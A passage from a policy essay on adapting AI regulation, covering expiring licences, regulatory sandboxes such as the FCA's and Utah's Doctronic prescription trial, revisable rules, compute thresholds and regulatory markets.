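Lawmakers could reduce the pressure by making permission expire. Makena kept its approval while its maker argued with the FDA, so the company benefited from delay. If a licence lapsed after six months unless the developer showed that it had met the conditions, delay would instead end the permission. The regulator would need a deadline too, or a good product could lose its licence because officials failed to act. The FDA's faster procedure, at seven months, would take up around half of a typical model's useful life. In an emergency, officials could suspend access first and hold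 a prompt hearing afterwards.

Developers could also prepare to withdraw a new model before expanding access to it. They might keep the previous version running so that customers could return to it, and warn customers in the contract that access to the new one was provisional. A regulator would find it much easier to order a return to the previous version than to shut down a service completely.

### The stage before the first licence

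Eichler and colleagues could start their first stage with a narrow group of patients because other rules already covered the earlier trials. An AI licence that started with the first outside partner would have no such rules before it, so internal use would be left uncovered.

That is why the table starts with internal use. A licence for that stage could limit what the model may do as well as who may use it. At first, staff might use a new model only to answer questions and write code that a person then checks. The developer would have to provide evidence before letting the model run experiments alone, and again before letting it change the training of its successor. Anthropic's 24-hour review and its promised 14-day wait are company versions of the same idea.

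Officials have less leverage over internal use than over sales, but they could make an honest record of internal use a condition of every later licence. A developer that wanted to sell its model in June would have to show logs of how its staff had used it since February, and a gap in the logs would count against it, as a missing trial counts against a drug company at the FDA. Most frontier developers need customers, so they would have a good reason to comply. For a company that never planned to sell its models, the internal licence would need its own inspections and penalties.

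## Regulatory sandboxes: supervised trials under relaxed rules

A regulatory sandbox is a smaller experiment than a staged licence for frontier models, which would need a new law and a regulator with authority over every stage. In a sandbox, a few firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to change the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) counts over fifty countries that have introduced sandboxes to encourage financial innovation.

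Governments use the word "sandbox" for two arrangements. In a rule-changing sandbox, officials waive or modify a legal requirement during the test. In an advisory sandbox, they only explain how the existing rules apply. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, reserves the term "regulatory sandbox" for the rule-changing kind. Advice can help a firm that doesn't know whether its product is legal, but not one that knows its product is illegal and thinks the law is out of date.

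### From application to exit at the FCA

Suppose a start-up has built an app that automatically moves people's savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, and it isn't clear what permission the app needs. The start-up applies to the FCA with a testing plan. Under the FCA's *Sandbox eligibility criteria*, it has to show a genuine need to test on real customers, for example because full authorization would cost too much for a short trial. It should already have done some testing and be able to compensate customers if something goes wrong. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, a product counts against the firm if it could harm consumers or the financial system, or help people get around their obligations.

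FCA staff then help the firm refine the plan, and accept the firm only once they have agreed on the details. The plan for the savings app might let 500 customers deposit up to £1,000 each for six months, and define success as no lost deposits and better interest for at least 90% of customers. Customers could then lose at most £500,000, so the FCA could require the start-up to hold that much in reserve. These limits matter because nobody yet knows how well the app works.

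The firm and the FCA also have to decide how the rules will apply to the test. The FCA can offer an informal steer, formal guidance for that one firm, or a restricted authorization. It may waive or modify one of its own rules, but it can't waive national or international law, according to its *Regulatory Sandbox* page. If guidance and waivers won't work, the FCA can promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. The letter protects the firm only from discipline by the FCA and only during the test, so a customer who loses money can still make a claim.

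When the trial ends, the firm reports its results and needs ordinary permission to carry on. The regulator can also use the trial to improve its rules. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) describes a group of firms that planned to issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency. They tested how the FCA's proposed requirements would work in practice. This seems a particularly good use of a sandbox, because the FCA could discover that a rule was unworkable before imposing it on everybody. The FCA can also learn a little from applications about what is coming. AI featured in 37% of them in 2026, up from 31% the year before.

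### What fundraising can't measure

The best-known evidence on sandboxes is Cornelli and colleagues' estimate of how the FCA's sandbox affects the amount of money firms raise. The FCA admits firms in groups at different times, so they could compare earlier entrants with firms that had not yet entered. Later entrants have to pass the same selection, which makes their fundraising before entry a better guide than that of other start-ups to what earlier entrants would have raised without the sandbox. The FCA picks firms with well-developed plans, which investors would probably like anyway.

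Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%, so a firm with a 20% chance of finding an investor would have a 30% chance. Sandbox firms were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. An earlier version of the study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, attributes the extra capital partly to lower regulatory costs or uncertainty, and partly to investors knowing more about firms that have entered. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found benefits for the wider industry too.

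None of this measures safety. Investors want a firm to grow, and a firm can grow quickly by selling a product that gradually harms its customers. If the FCA stopped a dangerous test in its second week, the sandbox would have worked, but the firm's fundraising would probably collapse. Money raised doesn't measure regulatory learning either. Investors will be less pleased with a trial that persuades officials to tighten a rule than with one that persuades them to relax it, but both trials are equally useful.

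Researchers could measure safety by comparing customers' losses and complaints at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. They could measure what regulators learn by counting the rules a regulator changed because of a trial and checking whether the changes helped. The stablecoin trial could provide evidence of learning if the FCA says which of its proposals it changed as a result.

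### AI sandboxes in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Under Article 57, a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time before putting it on the market, following a plan agreed with the national authority. The authority can stop the test if a serious risk cannot be reduced enough. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but still has to pay for damage to others. At the end, it gets a report it can use to help show that its system complies with the law. Article 58 covers procedures and makes access free for small firms in most cases. Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, under strict conditions, to build certain systems in the public interest.

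The member states originally had until August 2, 2026 to set up their sandboxes. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave them another year, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* adds that companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue will get better access to the sandboxes.

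Britain planned a sandbox that would change rules for participants and has so far opened an advisory one. *AI Growth Lab* (2025), from the technology department DSIT, proposed modifying rules across the economy for companies testing AI. The version launched in June 2026 covers only legal services. Taking part doesn't count as approval and the law stays the same, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). The government wants Parliament to pass a Regulating for Growth Bill that grants the powers to modify rules. Individual regulators are also running their own schemes. In November, MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a sandbox in which the medicines regulator will study how to evaluate digital mental health products.

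In the United States, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without some of the licenses they would normally need. The federal SANDBOX Act, a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply to the White House science office for exemptions from federal rules. An exemption would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. If a frontier model is useful for 10 to 15 months, ten years would cover eight to twelve generations of models.

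### Utah's prescription trial

Utah's sandbox has produced some of the most detailed results. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of AI Policy waive state requirements for companies testing AI. Since January 2026, the AI service Doctronic has been able to renew Utah residents' prescriptions, which normally only a licensed professional may do, for $4 each. Each agreement with a company must limit the product's scope and specify safeguards, disclosures to consumers, and reporting that the state can audit. Companies can propose their own safety benchmarks, but officials have to approve them, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

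Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. It can't start a new treatment, change one or prescribe controlled substances. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a plan in which the company's doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works mostly alone, with doctors checking a random sample. If the doctors found no serious errors in the first 250 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same 3/*n* rule used in drug trials. If they found none in all 1,250, that limit would fall to 0.24%.

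Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. The AI passed the other 28% of requests to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

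The 97% figure, which Doctronic has publicized, is generous. Suppose a renewal is wrong and each doctor independently has an 80% chance of noticing. Both will notice only 64% of the time, and the other 36% of such cases will count as agreement. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and based their decisions on what the AI had asked. If the AI didn't ask about a patient's kidneys, a doctor reading its notes might not consider them. Utah has started an independent review.

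Few people have used the service so far. Nonalgorithmic, citing company data obtained by journalists, reports that Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September and that the AI completed fewer than 600. Some of the other patients presumably saw a doctor or gave up. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit.

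There is better evidence that Utah's officials learned something. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides describe changes to the trial, including the removal of one drug from the list, outside checks on the company's data and clearer terms on liability. In May, officials also considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of AI Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Those records could reveal the kidney problem that the AI did not ask about.

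Utah managed relations with its own doctors less well. The state signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it in January, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because doctors were still approving every renewal and the state could cancel the trial at any time. They later set up a joint working group with the board.

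A state also can't waive federal law. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic needs its permission. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for it.

### Why frontier models fit poorly

Doctronic suits a sandbox because its job is narrow and doctors can judge each decision. It also needed an exemption from the law to operate, so Utah could demand monthly reports in return. By contrast, hardly any American law restricts how a frontier developer uses a new model internally, so the developer needs no exemption and has little reason to accept supervision.

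Frontier developers can still take part as suppliers. In July 2026, Anthropic joined the Supercharged Sandbox, a scheme in which it gives access to its Claude platform to firms testing products with the FCA (Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox* (2026)). The FCA may learn a lot about how financial firms use Claude, but nothing about Anthropic's unreleased models.

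A voluntary sandbox could also make undisclosed models look safer to officials than they are, because a company that has seen worrying test results has more reason to stay away. If two out of five developers bring their undisclosed models and both models behave well, officials still can't assume that the other three developers' models would do the same.

The potential harm is different too. The savings app could cost its customers at most £500,000, but nobody can set a reliable upper limit on the losses from a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. A promise to compensate the victims of such a break-in may therefore be worth little.

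### What a frontier sandbox would need

Lawmakers would first need a rule worth relaxing. California's proposed SB 27 would make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Suppose the wait were 30 days. A developer in a sandbox could start a few low-risk tasks on the first day if it let officials watch. The developer would gain up to a month, and officials would get records they would otherwise never see. Some of the risk would also arrive a month sooner, so the developer should first have to finish testing for dangerous abilities.

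The arrangement could borrow a good deal from Utah's, as this illustrative comparison shows.

| Part of the sandbox | Utah's prescription trial | A frontier model used for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to join | Exemption from prescribing rules | An earlier start than the waiting period allows |
| Defined use | Renewals of about 190 medicines | Named tasks, such as fixing bugs but not choosing training data |
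| Standard of comparison | Doctors' decisions on the same requests | Independent experts' decisions on the same changes to code |
| Containment | No controlled substances; difficult cases go to a doctor | No internet access; a cap on computing power; outside checks that both limits work |
| Evidence | Monthly company reports | Full logs and access to every version of the model |
| Time limit | One to three years | One or two months, then a new decision |

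Outsiders would have to check containment, given what happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. Experts would also have to review the code without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it, because they might otherwise judge one author's code more leniently.

Officials would also need legal powers that apply outside the sandbox. An order to stop a test achieves little if the company can leave at will and carry on with the same work. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed several gaps in British regulation, including powers to access models, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop. Britain would have to fill most of those gaps before opening a sandbox for frontier models.

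### Three common complaints

Critics can fairly call some sandboxes deregulation under another name. The British guide to sandboxes starts with a law that is holding back innovation and ends with the government making the exemption permanent and companies expanding. It includes no step for tightening a rule that turned out to be too weak. Supporters can reply that a trial is safer than repealing the rule, because officials can end the trial. The criticism is weaker for frontier AI, because there are few rules to remove and a sandbox would add supervision. It would be much stronger if lawmakers passed a waiting period and then exempted every large developer that asked.

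Sandboxes can also favor the firms that get in. The fundraising study supports this concern, because a firm that raises 15% more after the FCA selects it has an advantage over an equally good firm that was turned away. Regulators can reduce the unfairness by publishing their criteria and eventually applying any rule change to every firm. The FCA seems to attract plenty of newcomers, as 92% of the firms using its innovation services in 2026 were first-time users. Favoritism would be harder to avoid with frontier AI, where officials would work closely with the same few companies for years. A small developer without the staff to join would have to wait the full 30 days while its bigger rivals started work.

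Public reporting is often weak. Utah publishes its agreements and summaries of the results, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Contact Us* page says the state treats application materials as protected records. Journalists, not the state, revealed how few renewals the AI had completed. Under the EU's Act, the final report on a test becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

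A regulator could publish a few numbers, such as how often the company used the model and how many serious errors it made, without revealing trade secrets or, for a frontier developer, security details that attackers could use. It should choose and define these numbers before the test starts, as researchers do when they register a drug trial. Readers would then know in advance whether "agreement" with doctors meant matching the first doctor's opinion or the more favorable of two.

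## Rules designed to be revised

A sandbox can show officials that a rule is wrong, but passing a new statute to fix it can take years. Lawmakers can save time by deciding in advance who may revise a rule and what evidence a revision requires. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, describe a demanding version in which a government commits beforehand to re-examine a policy from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for the review.

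American regulators rarely do both. Four presidents in a row, from Carter to Clinton, told agencies to review their existing rules. McCray and colleagues collected 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified as planned adaptation. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept them. The highway safety agency studied how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule. Their search was informal and may have missed some good examples.

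The fullest example is the set of federal limits on air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarize the latest research, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to change the limit. The agency has missed deadlines and started several reviews only after lawsuits, but it has tightened some limits and relaxed others. Its rule on airborne particles first covered visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometers, and later those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness.

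Agencies have understandable reasons to avoid such reviews. Their budgets barely cover new rules, they don't want to look weak, and it's awkward to punish a company for breaking a rule that may soon be softened. Companies, too, may prefer a poor rule to a changing one. McCray and colleagues found that pressure for planned adaptation came from outside the agencies, so lawmakers who want regular reviews should probably require them and let outsiders sue when an agency misses a deadline.

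### Ways to change a rule without a new statute

| Device | Who can change what | Evidence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | An executive body can change certain details, such as a threshold | Whatever the statute names, such as cheaper training | Months, with time for objections or comments |
| Technical standard | A standards body can change the accepted way to meet a duty | Agreement among experts, many from industry | Often years |
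| Code of practice | Officials and experts can redraft it, and companies choose whether to sign | New research and experience with the code | Review at least every two years for the EU's code |
| Scheduled review | An agency can keep, tighten or relax its own rule | A fresh assessment of the research | Five years for American air standards, often longer in practice |
| Expiry date | The legislature must renew the rule or lose it | None, unless the law requires a report | On a fixed date |
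| Conditional duty | Nobody has to change anything, because the duty starts by itself | A test result or incident | At once |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses of AI and must check every year whether the list needs changes (European Commission, 2025). An American agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes exceptions for emergencies and for military or foreign affairs, and predicts that some AI rules would qualify. Using an exception would save time, but the public would lose its chance to comment beforehand.

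Late technical standards can delay a law that depends on them. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready. Pinsent Masons explains that the Commission proposed starting the duties only after it had confirmed that standards and guidelines were in place. Mondaq's *EU Commission proposes major changes to EU AI Act* adds that the proposal set final dates in case the standards never arrived. Without those dates, companies that help write standards would benefit from working slowly.

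The EU eventually chose fixed dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gained time. Postponing a duty gives standards bodies time to catch up but produces no evidence about whether the duty works.

A code of practice is easier to update, but companies can leave. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office will invite signatories to sign each update of its code for general-purpose models, and any of them may withdraw at any time. A company that withdrew would still have to comply with the AI Act and show its compliance another way.

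According to *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), expiry dates, or sunset clauses, keep obsolete rules from surviving through inertia. But they can also end useful rules. An American law that protected companies sharing information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget deadlock in Congress, and lawmakers did not revive it until November. An expiry date therefore suits a temporary restriction better than a reporting duty that officials rely on every month.

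### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Compute thresholds especially need revision, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ

after *t* years. With a threefold fall each year, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A developer could then train a model as capable as those the law was written for while using only a ninth of the threshold.

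The true rate is very uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that put it at roughly three or four. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI, a nonprofit that favors halting the development of superintelligent AI, estimates about 60 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

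| Yearly fall in computation needed | What a 10²⁶ capability takes after two years | Time until the threshold is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Epoch AI's best guess is that a compute threshold would be a hundred times too high by the time officials reviewed it, if they did so every two years. Compute thresholds could eventually stop working. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the example of a world in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

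Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes in method that help more at larger scales. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the same is true of today's methods, a developer far below the threshold will catch up more slowly. But those experiments used tiny models, and it is very uncertain whether the results extend to frontier models.

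### Whether to raise the threshold or lower it

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year, because the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose largest run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations last year would reach 10²⁶ this year.

Whether officials should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that it should fall no faster than efficiency improves, and perhaps more slowly, because society may get better at defending itself. A lower threshold would also burden start-ups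 and academics, and officials would have to supervise them all.

Heim and Koessler think the AI Act takes the first approach, because it defines "high impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to block, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission says it could also add other thresholds.

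The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April it still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). By late November it had apparently not changed the 2023 figure.

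California gives its officials less power. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review every year whether definitions such as "frontier model" still fit, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass as a bill. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in President Biden's October 2023 order. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations at the time of the order would require about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later.

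Lawmakers could avoid having to review the threshold by making it move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the computation used for the largest model. Officials would then have to know how much computation the largest run used, even if the model was undisclosed. A model could also fall below the threshold, and so outside the rules, without becoming any safer. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, this would happen to today's largest model in about 17 months.

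### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

Heim and Koessler would use computation only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would base the required safeguards on tests of those models' capabilities. Frontier developers' own safety frameworks already tie safeguards to capabilities. For example, a framework might require much stronger security once a model can seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. The requirement takes effect without any official revising a rule, but the company runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the condition.

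In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The change may have been sensible, because skilled insiders are very hard to stop, but a promise is a weak constraint if the company can change it just before it takes effect.

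When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any change and to check that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This is a reasonable position for one company, but if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry.

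SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change to their framework and a justification for it. Outsiders can see the change, but nobody has to approve it. A law could instead let companies tighten a condition immediately but make them wait 60 days before loosening one. Under that rule, the older security standard would still have applied to Claude Opus 4 at its release.

### Regulatory markets

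Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private organizations write and revise the detailed rules. They introduced the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would set technical requirements and check that the company meets them. The government would also check the regulators and revoke the license of any that perform badly.

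A private regulator could add a test within days of learning about a new kind of attack, without waiting for a legislature. It could also pay higher salaries than a government office. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on matters such as price and convenience, not on how well they protect the public, because they would all have to achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep their licenses.

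That reply works for common accidents but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 1% chance. The chance of five years without one is 99.5% for the first and 95.1% for the second, so the government would probably see two clean records and renew both licenses. It would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to supply.

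*Both eyes open* (2023) models a government that pays private regulators only when they catch unsafe behavior. In the model, companies adapt to how closely the regulators look, and the regulators have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying regulators unless they miss something they should have caught.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a variant that would exist alongside the current legal system and compete with it. It acknowledges that at least some of the experts would probably come from the frontier AI industry and might own shares in its companies. Its possible remedies include making staff sell those shares, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who recently worked in the industry.

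### Objections to flexible rules

Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a change to a threshold could alter their legal duties partway through a run. Officials can reduce this uncertainty by announcing changes early and exempting runs that have already started, though an exemption would encourage companies to start before the deadline. An outdated rule also creates uncertainty, because people expect it to change but don't know when. Broad standards, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, need fewer revisions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) tends to prefer them to very detailed rules, but such standards leave companies guessing what officials will consider reasonable.

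Industry can influence revisions to a rule more easily than it can influence a statute, because fewer people follow the revisions. Companies that signed the EU's code have formed a taskforce to help apply the code consistently, though the AI Office chairs the taskforce, according to the European Commission. Regulators can limit industry's influence by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule, as all five of McCray and colleagues' cases did. In aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but doesn't license aircraft. The authorities have adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations. The EU has an independent scientific panel for AI, whose members it appointed in June 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

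Critics can also object that changing a threshold is a political decision, since it determines which companies a law covers. European lawmakers can block a delegated act, but they don't vote on a code of practice. A legislature could keep more control by setting a range. For example, it might let officials move a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations but require a new statute to go outside that range.

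Flexible rules are least useful when officials don't know what is happening. In August 2026 the AI Office gained powers to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and impose fines. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, Gao reported. In November several advocacy groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the leaders to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

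A planned review can prompt people to gather information. McCray and colleagues argue that if everyone thinks a rule is permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research on whether it works. Before the EPA's reviews of airborne particles, Congress funded a ten-year research program on the main uncertainties. AI lawmakers could similarly require developers to submit the computation and test results for every large model, including internal ones, before each review of the threshold. They could also lower the threshold threefold each year unless the evidence showed that a smaller cut was safe. Developers that wanted a higher threshold would then have a reason to share what they know, though the AI Office would still have to examine some models to check the developers' figures.
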